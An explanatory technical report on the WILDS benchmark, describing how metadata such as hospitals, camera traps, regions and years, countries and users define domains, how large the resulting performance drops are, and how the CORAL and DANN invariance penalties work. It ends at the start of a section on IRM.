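# Hospitals, camera traps, regions, years and users as domains in the WILDS benchmark, and how invariance methods fared on them

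## What is the WILDS benchmark, and what does it count as a domain?

WILDS is a collection of ten datasets for testing machine-learning models on data that differs from their training data in ways that occur in practice. For example, a model trained on tissue slides from a few hospitals may be used at another hospital, or a shop's software may have to process reviews from new customers who write differently. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) adapted the datasets from collections that specialists in medicine, ecology, chemistry and other fields had already made. Every example has metadata recording where it came from, such as the hospital or the camera. The researchers used this metadata to group the examples into domains and to decide which domains to use for training and which for testing.

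The usual way of testing a model would not reveal such a problem. As the Stanford AI Lab describes it, researchers collect examples, split them at random, and train on one half and test on the other, so both halves follow the same distribution. A distribution shift occurs when the data a model is used on follows a different distribution from its training data.

Wildlife monitoring gives a simple example. Ecologists leave camera traps in the wild, fixed cameras that heat or motion sets off. All the photos from one trap share a background and a camera angle, and the mix of animals differs from trap to trap. Koh and colleagues trained a species classifier on photos from more than 200 traps. It scored 47.0 on fresh photos from those same traps and 31.0 on photos from other traps. (The measure is macro F1, out of 100. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall; macro F1 computes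 it for each species and takes the average, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one.)

The 47.0 is the model's in-distribution (ID) performance, its score on data like the training data. The 31.0 is its out-of-distribution (OOD) performance, its score on data from the shifted distribution. The model was trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of adjusting a model to make its average loss over the training examples as low as possible. ERM ignores the domain labels, so a method that uses them has to beat ERM to be worth using.

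### The formal setting

Koh and colleagues write each example as a triple $(x, y, d)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the label to predict and $d$ is the domain. Each domain has its own fixed distribution $P_d$ over such triples. The training and test distributions are both mixtures of these domain distributions, with different weights:

$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{train}} P_d \qquad\qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_{d} q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

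The weight $q_d$ is the share of the data that comes from domain $d$, and a weight of zero means the domain is absent. Under this model, a hospital's slides look the same in the training set and the test set, and the shift comes only from changes in each hospital's share of the data.

In *domain generalization*, none of the test domains appear in the training data, as with the new camera traps, and the usual aim is a low average error on the test data. In *subpopulation shift*, every test domain also appears in the training data, but the proportions differ. For example, a filter for toxic comments may train on comments that mention many demographic groups, some of them rarely. Here the aim is a low error on the domain where the model does worst. This is equivalent to a low error under the least favourable mixture of test domains, since that mixture puts all its weight on the worst domain.

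Some datasets are hybrids, where the test domains are new under one grouping but not under another. In FMoW, a set of satellite images, each domain combines the year of the image with its region of the world. The test years all come after the training years, so no (year, region) pair in the test set appears in training. But if the same images are grouped by region alone, every region appears in both sets. Researchers therefore train models on earlier years, test them on later ones, and report accuracy in the worst region.

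The formula doesn't relate the $P_d$ of a new domain to the $P_d$ of the training domains, so mathematically a new hospital's slides could look like anything. Koh and colleagues note that the training and test domains are typically similar, which makes the problem tractable. But that is an assumption about hospitals and cameras, and any method for domain generalization has to specify more precisely how the domains are similar. Knowing the value of $d$ at test time doesn't help by itself, because the model has no training examples with that value.

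### Ten datasets and their domains

| Dataset | Input | Label | Metadata field that defines the domain | Domains | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | camera trap photo | animal species | camera | 323 | domain generalization |
| Camelyon17 | patch of a tissue slide | tumour or not | hospital | 5 | domain generalization |
| RxRx1 | microscope image of cells | genetic treatment | experimental batch | 51 | domain generalization |
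| OGB-MolPCBA | molecular graph | results of 128 lab assays | scaffold (structural family) | 120,084 | domain generalization |
| GlobalWheat | photo of a wheat field | boxes around wheat heads | place and time of the photo session | 47 | domain generalization |
| CivilComments | online comment | toxic or not | demographic identity mentioned | 16 | subpopulation shift |
| FMoW | satellite image | land use | year and region | 16 × 5 | hybrid |
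| PovertyMap | satellite image | asset wealth | country, and urban or rural | 23 × 2 | hybrid |
| Amazon | product review | star rating | user | 3,920 | hybrid |
| Py150 | Python code | next token | code repository | 8,421 | hybrid |

The rest of this report focuses mostly on five of these datasets. Their domains are hospitals in Camelyon17, camera traps in iWildCam, regions and years in FMoW, countries in PovertyMap, and users in Amazon. These are the kinds of domains people tend to have in mind when they hope to use metadata to teach a model what to ignore.

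The Amazon dataset has 3,920 users, with 1,252 for training, 1,334 for validation and 1,334 for testing. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) gives the same total, but the original paper's overview gives 2,586. The 2021 update, WILDS 2.0, added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets. It did not change the labelled data or the metrics, so scores from before and after the update are comparable.

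Researchers therefore define domains in WILDS by choosing metadata fields. In the WILDS software package, users name the fields they want, and a helper object groups the examples by those fields. Researchers have grouped the same data in different ways. *Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) treats each patient as a domain in the Camelyon17 slides, which come from 43 patients at five hospitals. On FMoW, *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) uses years as the training domains and regions only for scoring. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) keeps the original splits and camera-trap domains but adds metadata such as the time of day and the height of the sun. None of these choices is wrong, but they mean that "invariant across domains" can describe different demands on the same images.

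### Choosing the datasets, and measuring the drop

Koh and colleagues had three criteria for including a dataset: the shift had to cause a large drop in performance, the dataset had to be realistic, and the training data had to contain something a method could use to do better, which they called "potential leverage".

One way to measure the drop is to hold back some examples from the training domains, test the model on those, and compare the result with its score on the test domains. This is called the *train-to-train* comparison because its ID score comes from both training and testing on the training distribution. However, the two scores come from different data, and one set may be harder than the other. For example, wheat heads are harder to pick out where they grow densely, so a model might do badly on a densely planted country even if it had trained only on that country. In that case,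 the shift would not explain the low score.

Comparing a model's accuracy on familiar and new domains can give a misleading measure of the effect of distribution shift. Koh and colleagues trained a model on Amazon reviews of books, films and television, home and kitchen goods, and electronics. It reached 75.4% accuracy on those categories and 75.2% on reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, which were new to it. A model trained on clothing reviews got 83.0% on the same test, so the shift had lowered the first model's accuracy by almost 8 points. The first model scored 83.1% on beauty products, which were also new to it, but that higher score doesn't mean the shift improved its accuracy.

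A fair measure keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data. Ideally, researchers would train a second model only on the test domains, but it would need as many labelled examples as the first, and none of the ten datasets has enough. Instead, they use a *mixed-to-test* comparison, in which they replace some of the original training examples with part of the test data, keep the training set about the same size, and evaluate on held-out test data. For GlobalWheat, accuracy was 63.3% with this mixed training and 49.6% with the official training set, a gap of 13.7 points that differences in difficulty cannot explain. The mixed training also tests whether one model can fit both sets of domains at once. If anything, the comparison understates the gap, because the mixed model has to fit the old domains as well as the new ones.

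A train-to-train comparison is still reasonable when many domains are split at random between training and test, since the two sets should then be about equally hard. This justifies using it on iWildCam and Py150. Camelyon17's headline gap also comes from a train-to-train comparison, but the argument is much weaker with only five hospitals. For Amazon, the benchmark's ID figure is average accuracy and its OOD figure is accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile, so the gap reflects variation between users, some of whom may just write less informative reviews.

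Koh and colleagues chose training settings and stopping times with an *OOD validation set*, labelled data from domains in neither the training set nor the test set. They used the same settings for the ID scores. This makes the ID scores slightly lower than they could have been, which slightly narrows all the gaps.

Several plausible shifts failed the test because they reduced accuracy too little. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 did almost as well on reviews from 2014 to 2018 as a model trained on those later years. The largest difference was 1.1 points, in 2018. Yelp reviews showed similarly modest drops across time and across users. Accuracy for the Yelp reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0%, compared with the 60.1% expected from chance variation alone. In BDD100K, a driving dataset, the task was to identify which kinds of object appear in a photo. A model trained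 only on New York photos was 87.9% accurate on photos from New York and 86.9% accurate on photos from California.

In a different case, a model used New York police records to predict whether a pedestrian whom officers had stopped was carrying a weapon. Its precision was 13.5% for Black pedestrians and 36.2% for white ones. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians did not close the gap (precision for them was then 13.1%), so the mix of the training data was not the cause. Koh and colleagues suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, perhaps because of biased policing.

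These exclusions affect how to read the results on the other ten datasets, because they make WILDS a selection of splits on which ordinary training does badly, rather than a sample of all the ways to split data by metadata. A shift between years is damaging in satellite images but nearly harmless in product reviews, so the presence of a metadata field is little evidence of whether models will do worse when it changes. The selection also leaves other methods plenty of room to improve on ERM, so a failure to do so is more telling than it would be on datasets where ERM was already fine.

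The researchers judged the realism of the data, the task with its metric, and the split separately. Macro F1 is the more realistic metric for wildlife because conservationists often care most about rare species. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photos and testing it at night would be an unrealistic split, since any sensible developer would include night photos from the start. Earlier benchmarks often used artificial shifts, such as recoloured handwritten digits or a switch from cartoons to photographs. Those are useful for controlled experiments, but a model robust to one kind of shift may not be robust to another.

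The last criterion is leverage, meaning that the training data should give methods information they can use to handle the shift. No model can cope with an arbitrary shift, so Koh and colleagues made sure that each training set covers several domains and comes with domain labels and other metadata. They hoped that methods could use these to learn what varies between domains and disregard it. The number of training domains varies across the benchmark. For example, iWildCam has more than 200 training cameras, while Camelyon17 has three training hospitals.

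By 2020 invariance was the central idea of the field. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sorts a decade of methods into four strategies for learning invariant predictors. If stain colour differs between the training hospitals but the look of a tumour cell does not, penalising whatever differs should push a model to rely on the cells, which should also help it at a new hospital. Some theory also supported this approach. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) restates a 2019 theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues that a linear predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains, provided that the training domains are diverse enough and the data meets certain other conditions.

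## What do the hospital, camera, region, year and user labels capture?

An invariance method looks for what stays the same across domains, so its usefulness depends on what differs between them. A metadata field is only a proxy for those differences. The hospital's name, for example, stands in for differences in dyes, scanners and patients. When the domain changes, the inputs may look different, some labels may become more or less common (a *label shift*), or the correct label for the same input may change. Several of these changes often happen together.

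Koh and colleagues trained ERM models on each of the five datasets. In the table, "familiar domains" means new examples from the training domains. The last column gives the mixed-to-test result, from models whose training data also included some data from the test domains.

| Dataset | Metric | Familiar domains | New domains | New domains, after mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | average accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% | 82.9% |
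| iWildCam | macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 | not run |
| FMoW | accuracy in the worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% | 48.6% |
| PovertyMap | lower of the urban and rural correlations | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Amazon | accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 57.3% | 53.8% | not run |

### Hospitals in Camelyon17

The input is a 96-by-96-pixel patch of a microscope slide, and the model predicts whether the central 32-by-32 square contains any tumour. The slides show lymph node sections from breast cancer patients and come from a Dutch collection described in *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients* (Litjens, Bandi and colleagues, 2018). In the original Camelyon17 competition, entrants had to judge how far the cancer had spread in each patient, and all five hospitals contributed slides to both the training and the test set. Koh and colleagues simplified the task to classifying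 patches, and made the split harder by using different hospitals for training and testing.

Pathologists outlined the tumours on only 50 of the competition's 1,000 slides, ten from each hospital, and these 50 make up the WILDS version. Three hospitals supply the 302,436 training patches, the fourth supplies the OOD validation set of 34,904, and the fifth the test set of 85,054. The researchers chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most distinctive.

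The choice of test hospital has a large effect on the result. ERM's accuracy was 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth, though neither was in the training data. The first figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers stopped training when accuracy on the fourth hospital was highest. Even so, accuracy clearly differs between new hospitals, so the dataset can't measure a single figure for all of them.

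In an ordinary slide, about 95% of the patches contain no tumour, so a model that always predicted "no tumour" would look very accurate. To avoid this, Koh and colleagues kept almost all the tumour patches and discarded normal ones at random until each hospital had equal numbers of both. This makes average accuracy a sensible metric. It also removes label shift, the differences in the proportion of tumour patches that would normally exist between hospitals, so the remaining differences are mostly in appearance.

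Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes that difference mainly to staining. Tissue is nearly colourless under a microscope, so laboratories dye it, and the colours vary between laboratories. The "H&E" in the title above stands for the dyes haematoxylin and eosin. The hospitals' scanners also differ. *Generalization of Deep Learning in Digital Pathology* lists three models, from three manufacturers, for the slides of Camelyon17 and its predecessor, Camelyon16. In Camelyon16, two hospitals digitised their own slides, each on a different scanner, according to *Head and Neck Cancer Detection in Digitized Whole-Slide Histology*.

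The hospital label can reflect both the scanner and the dye, without separating their effects. This may not matter if a model only needs to cope with unfamiliar colours. It matters more to a hospital that replaces its scanner, because its slides will look different while its domain label stays the same. Patients may also differ, as some hospitals see older or sicker people. With only ten slides per hospital, an unusual tumour in one patient can easily look like a property of the hospital.

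To check whether the fifth hospital's patches were harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides, picked at random, into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine slides rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The added slide held roughly 5,000 patches, about 6% of the test patches and less than 2% of the enlarged training set. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that accuracy had been low largely because the training set had no slides from this hospital. The size of the gain is uncertain, because accuracy on this dataset varies a lot between training runs.

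Mixed training still left accuracy about 10 points below the 93.2% for familiar hospitals. However, the 93.2% comes from patches of the same 30 slides that the model trained on. Koh and colleagues cut the patches by moving a 96-pixel-wide window across each slide 32 pixels at a time, so neighbouring patches share two-thirds of their area. A validation patch can therefore contain tissue that also appears in the training patches. The drop from 93.2% to 70.3% combines the effects of a new hospital and new slides, and the dataset has no new slides from the training hospitals to separate the two.

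### Camera traps in iWildCam

This dataset has 203,029 photos from 323 camera traps in several parts of the world. The model assigns each photo to one of 182 classes. One class is "empty", which covers about a third of the photos, and the rest are animals. Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras to the sets at random:

| Set | Cameras | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| OOD validation | 32 | 14,961 |
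| OOD test | 48 | 42,791 |
| ID validation | from the training cameras | 7,314 |
| ID test | from the training cameras | 8,154 |

The ID photos come from different days than the training photos. This matters because a camera trap takes photos in short bursts, and photos from the same burst are nearly identical. In the first version of the dataset, the ID test could include a photo taken a few seconds after one in the training set. The WILDS *v2.0.0* release notes describe the correction, which keeps all of a camera's photos from one day in the same set. The score of 47.0 comes from the corrected version, so familiar backgrounds can still explain it, but near-duplicates from the same burst can't.

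Lighting, colours, vegetation, viewing angle and the animals themselves all differ between cameras. The most common animals in the dataset include the ocellated turkey, which lives in and around the Yucatán Peninsula, and the impala, which lives in Africa, so no camera will photograph both. A model that recognises a camera's background can therefore rule out most species without using the animal's appearance.

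Predicting species from the background works well at a familiar camera, and ERM encourages it because it lowers the training loss. At a new camera, the background may resemble that of a training camera with quite different animals. Koh and colleagues suspect that their models learned to associate particular species with particular places and that this explains much of the drop in performance, but they didn't run an experiment to isolate the effect. Still, unlike the hospital label in Camelyon17, the camera label clearly captures both a change of scenery and a change in how common each class is.

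Some information about location may still be useful to a model. The kind of habitat might help it identify animals at a new camera, although the exact tree behind an animal would not. For example, an impala is unlikely to appear in a forest in Guatemala. A method that removed everything that differed between cameras could remove this information as well.

Macro F1 fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell only from 75.7% to 71.6%. Accuracy depends mostly on empty photos and common species, so the model's performance probably fell most on rarer species.

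Comparing sets of cameras is difficult even with a suitable metric. Macro F1 was higher on the 32 validation cameras (37.4) than on the test cameras, but accuracy was much lower (62.7%). Koh and colleagues say accuracy was lower because the validation cameras happened to have fewer empty photos. They also note that macro F1 averages only over the classes present in a set, so a difficult species affects the score only for groups of cameras that photographed it. They expect the ID–OOD gap to remain under a stricter comparison because it is so large, but they recommend a mixed-to-test experiment to measure its true size.

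Giving every class equal weight in training lowered the macro F1 score on new cameras to 26.2, which makes it less likely that the shortage of rare animals in the training set is the whole problem. The link between species and places could still be part of it, since a rare animal may appear in front of only one or two backgrounds however much weight it gets.

The number of photos per camera also varies greatly, from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. Since there are 182 classes, even a typical camera has too few photos to show what most species look like there. Any method that compares cameras has to work from these small samples.

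Some of the species labels are also wrong, because some ecologists label a whole burst of photos at once, including any taken after the animal has left. These errors limit the score a model can reach, but they affect familiar and new cameras alike, so they shouldn't create a gap in scores between them.

### Regions and years in FMoW

In FMoW (Functional Map of the World), a model classifies the use of the land or building in a colour satellite image. There are 62 categories, such as shopping mall, road bridge and recreational facility. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2012, the OOD validation set has 19,915 from 2013 to 2015, and the OOD test set has 22,108 from 2016 and 2017. An ID test set of 11,327 images covers the same years as the training set. Training and test images never show the same location, so a model can't rely on recognising a building it saw in training.

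Averaged over the world, the passage of time did moderate damage. ERM's accuracy was 59.7% on the earlier test images and 53.0% on the later ones, and it was down to 48.1% for 2017, the last year. Splitting the results by region gives a very different picture:

| Region | Accuracy before 2013 | Accuracy in 2016–2017 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% | −10.8 |
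| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% | −2.8 |

On the earlier images, Africa was one of the two regions where the model did best, well ahead of Europe and Asia. On the later images, it was by far the worst. This large failure appears only when region and year are considered together, because the model did well in Africa on data from the training years and its worldwide average declined only gradually from year to year.

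The cause is less clear. A shortage of training images doesn't seem to explain it fully, because Africa and Oceania both have far fewer than most regions, yet Oceania had the highest accuracy in the later years. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania resemble those in regions with plenty of data, while Africa is more distinctive and may have changed more over the period.

The researchers also point to label shift. Africa's mix of categories differs sharply from that of the other regions, with many more single-unit homes and far fewer recreational facilities. This difference can't fully explain why accuracy fell over time within Africa, because unless the African mix itself changed, it should have lowered accuracy on the earlier images too. The researchers found no comparably large change in the categories before and after 2013 in the dataset as a whole, but Africa supplies so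 few of the images that a change there might be hard to see.

Year labels also capture which satellites were in orbit, but a new sensor is probably not the main cause of the decline in accuracy. The WorldView-3 satellite began operating in 2014, between the training and test periods. If it were responsible, accuracy should have dropped suddenly when its images arrived, but Koh and colleagues found a gradual decline.

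The mixed-to-test comparison replaced half of the training images with images from 2013 onwards and kept the total the same. Accuracy in the worst region rose from 32.3% to 48.6%, and average accuracy on the later images rose from 53.0% to 57.4%. Average accuracy on the earlier images fell only slightly, from 59.7% to 59.0%, so one model can handle both periods. The gap between the average and the worst region shrank from about 21 points to 9, so a regional difference remains even without the time shift, but it is much smaller.

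Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, examined how much of the drop came from images whose features were unlike those in the training data, and how much came from a changed relationship between the features and the correct label. Features here are the numbers that the network computes for an image just before its final classification step.

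Let $P$ be the distribution of images in the training years and $Q$ the distribution in the test years. For a given set of feature values $z$, let $R_P(z)$ and $R_Q(z)$ be the model's average loss on training-period and test-period images with those features. The two can only be compared where both periods have images, so the researchers defined a shared distribution $S$, which gives the most weight to features that are common in both. The increase in loss then splits into three parts:

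$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]=\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q-R_P]+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)$$

The first part is large if the images that both periods share were already the difficult ones in training. The second is large if images with the same features have become harder to label correctly, for example because a type of building now serves another purpose. The third is large if the model does badly on images that are common in the test years but rare or absent in the training years. The three parts add up to the total because the intermediate terms cancel.

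To estimate $S$, Cai and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict from the features whether an image came from the training period or the test period. Images it couldn't confidently assign to either period count as shared and get more weight in the calculation. For the ERM model on FMoW, the parts due to changed features were larger than the middle part. Most of the drop therefore seems to come from a changed mix of images, and less from images with the same features but different labels.

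This result concerns accuracy over the whole test set, so it doesn't show that the same explanation holds for Africa. It also depends on the features of one network, and another model trained on the same images could give a different split. For example, if a network discards a detail that distinguishes two kinds of building, a change in how common each kind is can look like a change in the label.

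### Countries in PovertyMap

In PovertyMap, the model estimates the wealth of a village from a satellite image. The target is an index based on the possessions that households reported in surveys. These surveys are expensive, and most African countries go at least four years between national surveys. A model that worked across borders could fill in the gaps. The dataset covers 19,669 villages in 23 African countries between 2009 and 2016. Each image has seven channels from the Landsat satellite and an eighth, from another satellite, that shows the brightness of lights at night.

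Because this dataset is small, Koh and colleagues repeated the experiment over five *folds*, each with a different division of the countries. In each fold, the training set has about 10,000 images from 13 or 14 countries. The OOD validation set has about 4,000 images from 4 or 5 other countries, and the OOD test set has about 4,000 from the remaining 4 or 5. The ID validation and test sets each have about 1,000 images from the training countries. Averaging over the folds makes the result less dependent on which countries are in the test set, a protection that Camelyon17 lacks because it has only one test hospital.

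The metric is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual wealth. It is 1 if the predictions rise in a perfect straight line with actual wealth and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Urban areas were richer than rural ones in all the countries, so a model can get a high overall correlation just by distinguishing urban from rural areas. The benchmark therefore computes the correlation separately for urban and rural areas and reports the lower of the two.

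ERM's correlation across all places fell slightly, from 0.82 in familiar countries to 0.78 in new ones, but the lower of its urban and rural correlations fell much more, from 0.57 to 0.45. In a new country, the model was still good at separating towns from villages but noticeably worse at ranking one village against another.

Koh and colleagues use roofs to illustrate how a model could fail when applied to a new country. Earlier researchers found that in Kenya and Uganda, thatched roofs tend to indicate poorer households and metal roofs richer ones. In another country, metal roofs might indicate poverty. A model that had learned the Kenyan pattern would then recognize the roofs correctly but predict the wrong level of wealth. This differs from the staining problem in Camelyon17, where the evidence for the right answer is still in the image but looks unfamiliar.

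The roof example is a hypothesis, though, and the same paper lists roof type among the more dependable signs of wealth. It is also unclear how much the models could learn from roofs, because each Landsat pixel covers a square about 30 metres on a side, which is too coarse to show most single houses. At best, a model could detect the average colour of a settlement. Crop health is a similar case, and probably easier to see at this resolution. Green fields may indicate a prosperous village in one climate but mean little in another, where farmers grow different crops.

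To find out how much country borders mattered, the researchers trained a model on the same number of images, drawn evenly from all 23 countries. In the test countries, the rural correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.60 and the urban one from 0.59 to 0.65. The overall correlation reached 0.83. The drop disappeared once the model had some examples from each country, even though it had fewer from each of the original ones.

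The model may have improved because it learned what wealth looks like in the new countries, or because it learned which neighbourhoods are rich. Villages close to each other tend to be similarly wealthy, and each image is nearly 7 kilometres across, so images of neighbouring villages can overlap. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can use such overlaps to memorise places within the training countries, and they consider this reasonable, since anyone with more labelled villages would benefit in the same way. But the mixed training set lets a model do the same in the test countries. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the lack of labelled neighbours, which a rule that holds across countries could not make up for.

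Rural places are also difficult everywhere, partly because the survey organisers protect privacy by shifting the recorded coordinates by up to 10 kilometres in rural areas, compared with up to 2 kilometres in urban ones. An image may therefore not be centred on the village, or may miss it altogether. When the researchers removed the night-light channel, the correlation in new countries fell by 0.04 overall and by 0.06 in rural areas. The lights were evidently useful even where the countryside is uniformly dark, so it is risky to decide by intuition which signals a model should ignore.

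### Users in Amazon

The Amazon task is to predict a review's star rating, from one to five, from its text. The domain is the reviewer, and the sets are as follows:

| Set | Users | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,252 | 245,502 |
| OOD validation | 1,334 | 100,050 |
| OOD test | 1,334 | 100,050 |
| ID validation | 626 of the training users | 46,950 |
| ID test | 626 of the training users | 46,950 |

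The original paper also gives other counts, some from an older version and some by mistake. Its main text gives 5,008 training users. The WILDS team later explained that it had cut the number of reviewers to a quarter to speed up training, and a quarter of 5,008 is 1,252. The paper's overview gives a total of 2,586 users, which includes only one of the two groups of 1,334. One appendix table lists 662 users, but the correct number is 626, since 626 users with 75 reviews each make 46,950 reviews.

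*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) still lists the old Amazon figures of 7,676 users and just over a million training reviews. That is four times as many training reviews as in the current version, so a reader comparing Amazon scores from different papers should check which version each one used. When it announced the smaller dataset, the WILDS team warned the benchmark's users that some of the changes would disrupt experiments already in progress.

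ERM's accuracy on new users averaged 71.9% and was 53.8% at the 10th percentile, which gives the benchmark's official gap of 18.1 points. Accuracy for individual users ranged from 12% to 100%.

Part of that spread is due to chance. Each user has only 75 test reviews, so some would score poorly even if the model were equally good for everyone. Koh and colleagues calculated that in that case, with the same average accuracy, the 10th percentile would be 65.4%. Chance therefore accounts for about 6.5 of the 18.1 points, and the other 11.6 reflect real differences between users.

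Most of those differences are not due to users being new. For users in the training set, the average was 74.7% and the 10th percentile was 57.3%. For new users, the average was 2.8 points lower and the 10th percentile was 3.5 points lower, much smaller drops than the official gap suggests. A method that made a model work as well for new users as for familiar ones would still leave most of that gap.

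The user label captures differences in what people buy, how much they write and what they think deserves five stars. In examples from Koh and colleagues, one reviewer gives a pair of shoes five stars while complaining that the colour fades very quickly, and another takes off a star because an otherwise good product tilts forward. If two people would write the same review but give different ratings, no single rule for predicting stars from text can be right for both.

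Two examples can't show how common this is, and the researchers didn't measure it separately. They did test whether the uneven distribution of star ratings was to blame by giving each rating equal weight in training, but the 10th-percentile accuracy on new users fell to 52.0%. Equal weighting also wouldn't correct for individual users' standards.

To have enough reviews for both training and evaluation, Koh and colleagues included only users with at least 150 reviews after filtering. They also removed reviews with duplicate text. Most customers write far fewer than 150 reviews, so the results describe differences among very active reviewers. A shop would soon have some rated reviews from such people to learn from, and the researchers suggest adapting predictions to each user as one possible approach. An adapted model would use a reviewer's habits, which an invariant model would have to ignore.

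## How do the methods use a domain label?

The methods described here use domain labels only during training. At a new hospital, a model trained with any of them receives a patch of a slide without the hospital's name, just as an ERM model does. During training, each method uses the labels to divide every *minibatch* (the small set of examples used for a single update of the model) into groups, then either compares the groups or changes how much each one counts toward the update.

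It helps to think of the network as having two parts. The *featurizer* computes an input's features, and the *classifier* turns them into a prediction. CORAL, DANN and IRM all add a penalty to the ordinary loss. If a minibatch contains $k$ domains, and $L_d$ is the average loss on the examples from domain $d$, training lowers

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{d} L_d+\lambda\cdot\text{penalty}$$

The researcher chooses the penalty weight $\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is zero, only prediction errors matter. With a larger value, the model makes more errors on the training domains in return for a smaller penalty. Group DRO has no penalty and instead changes the weights in the average.

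### Matching the features: CORAL and DANN

CORAL (short for correlation alignment) and DANN both train the featurizer to produce features with the same distribution in every domain. Sagawa and colleagues trace the idea to earlier theoretical work, in which the gap between ID and OOD performance depends on how much the two distributions differ. If slides from every hospital produce similar features, slides from a new hospital should give the classifier features like those it was trained on.

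In each training step, CORAL passes the minibatch through the featurizer and computes two things for each domain: the mean of the features, $\mu_d$, and their covariance matrix, $C_d$, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The penalty is the squared difference between domains, averaged over all pairs of domains in the minibatch:

$$\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{d<e}\Big(\lVert\mu_d-\mu_e\rVert^2+\lVert C_d-C_e\rVert_F^2\Big)$$

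The second term sums the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. The step ends by updating the featurizer and the classifier as usual.

Suppose a minibatch has three patches from each of two hospitals, and the featurizer produces only two features. Hospital A's patches have the features (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), and hospital B's have (2, 3), (3, 2) and (4, 1). The means are (2, 2) and (3, 2), so the first term is $1^2+0^2=1$. Both features have a variance of 1 at both hospitals, but they rise together at A, while at B one rises as the other falls:

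$$C_A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad C_B=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The two off-diagonal entries each differ by 2, which adds $4+4=8$. The penalty is therefore 9, and with $\lambda=0.1$ it adds 0.9 to the loss.

The size of the penalty depends on the implementation. For instance, *algorithms/deepCORAL.py source*, from another benchmark, averages the squared differences over the entries instead of adding them up. In the example, the mean term would become 0.5 and the covariance term 2, for a total of 2.5. Values of $\lambda$ are therefore not comparable across implementations, and the balance between the two terms also differs.

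CORAL originally penalised only differences in covariance between domains. As Sagawa and colleagues point out, the WILDS version also penalises differences in means. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, found that in a simple model, penalising the means can remove a feature completely, while penalising only the covariances just reduces its influence. The model's featurizer multiplies a single input feature by a weight $w$ and its classifier multiplies the result by a weight $\theta$, so the feature affects the prediction with strength $w\theta$. A difference in means adds a penalty proportional to $w^2$, but a difference in variances adds one proportional to $w^4$, which is negligible when $w$ is small.

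For a penalty of the first kind, the strength of the feature at the end of training is

$$|w\theta|=\frac{\max\!\big(0,\;|a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda\gamma)}\big)}{m}$$

Here $a$ measures how well the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ measures how much it differs between domains, and $m$ measures how sharply the loss curves. $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, a standard way to keep weights small during training. The feature disappears once $\lambda$ reaches $(a^2/\mu-\mu)/\gamma$. This threshold is higher for a feature that predicts the label well and differs little between domains, so some values of $\lambda$ can remove a misleading feature and keep a useful one. Wang and colleagues confirmed the predicted behaviour in small controlled experiments, including one using images of handwritten digits.

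The formula also implies that without weight decay the penalty on the means has no effect on the final predictions. The network can reduce the penalty by making $w$ smaller and $\theta$ larger, which leaves their product unchanged. In the two-hospital example, halving the features and doubling the classifier's weights gives identical predictions but cuts the penalty from 9 to 0.75. Koh and colleagues used no weight decay on iWildCam or FMoW, but the result may not apply there, because their networks are much more complicated than this model and they stopped training early.

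DANN has no fixed formula for the difference between domains. Instead, it trains a second network, the *discriminator*, to predict from the features which domain an example came from. Each training step makes two opposing updates. One changes the discriminator to lower its own loss, $L_{\text{disc}}$. The other changes the featurizer and classifier to lower

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_d L_d-\lambda L_{\text{disc}}$$

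Because of the minus sign, the featurizer's updates make the discriminator's task harder. If training succeeds, even a good discriminator does no better than chance, which is 50% accuracy for two equally common domains.

This condition is stricter than CORAL's. Suppose a feature is always $-1$ or $1$ in one domain, with equal probability. In another domain it is 0 three-quarters of the time, and otherwise $-2$ or $2$ with equal probability. The mean is 0 and the variance is 1 in both domains, so CORAL's penalty is zero, but a discriminator could identify the domain every time. However, DANN's penalty depends on its discriminator, which may miss a real difference if it learns too slowly. Sagawa and colleagues gave the featurizer, classifier and discriminator separate learning rates, whereas DANN's inventors used the same rate for all three.

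Koh and colleagues tested CORAL but not DANN. Sagawa and colleagues tested both in WILDS 2.0, but in versions that match labelled examples to unlabelled ones and ignore which hospital or camera each example came from.

### Matching the relation to the label: IRM

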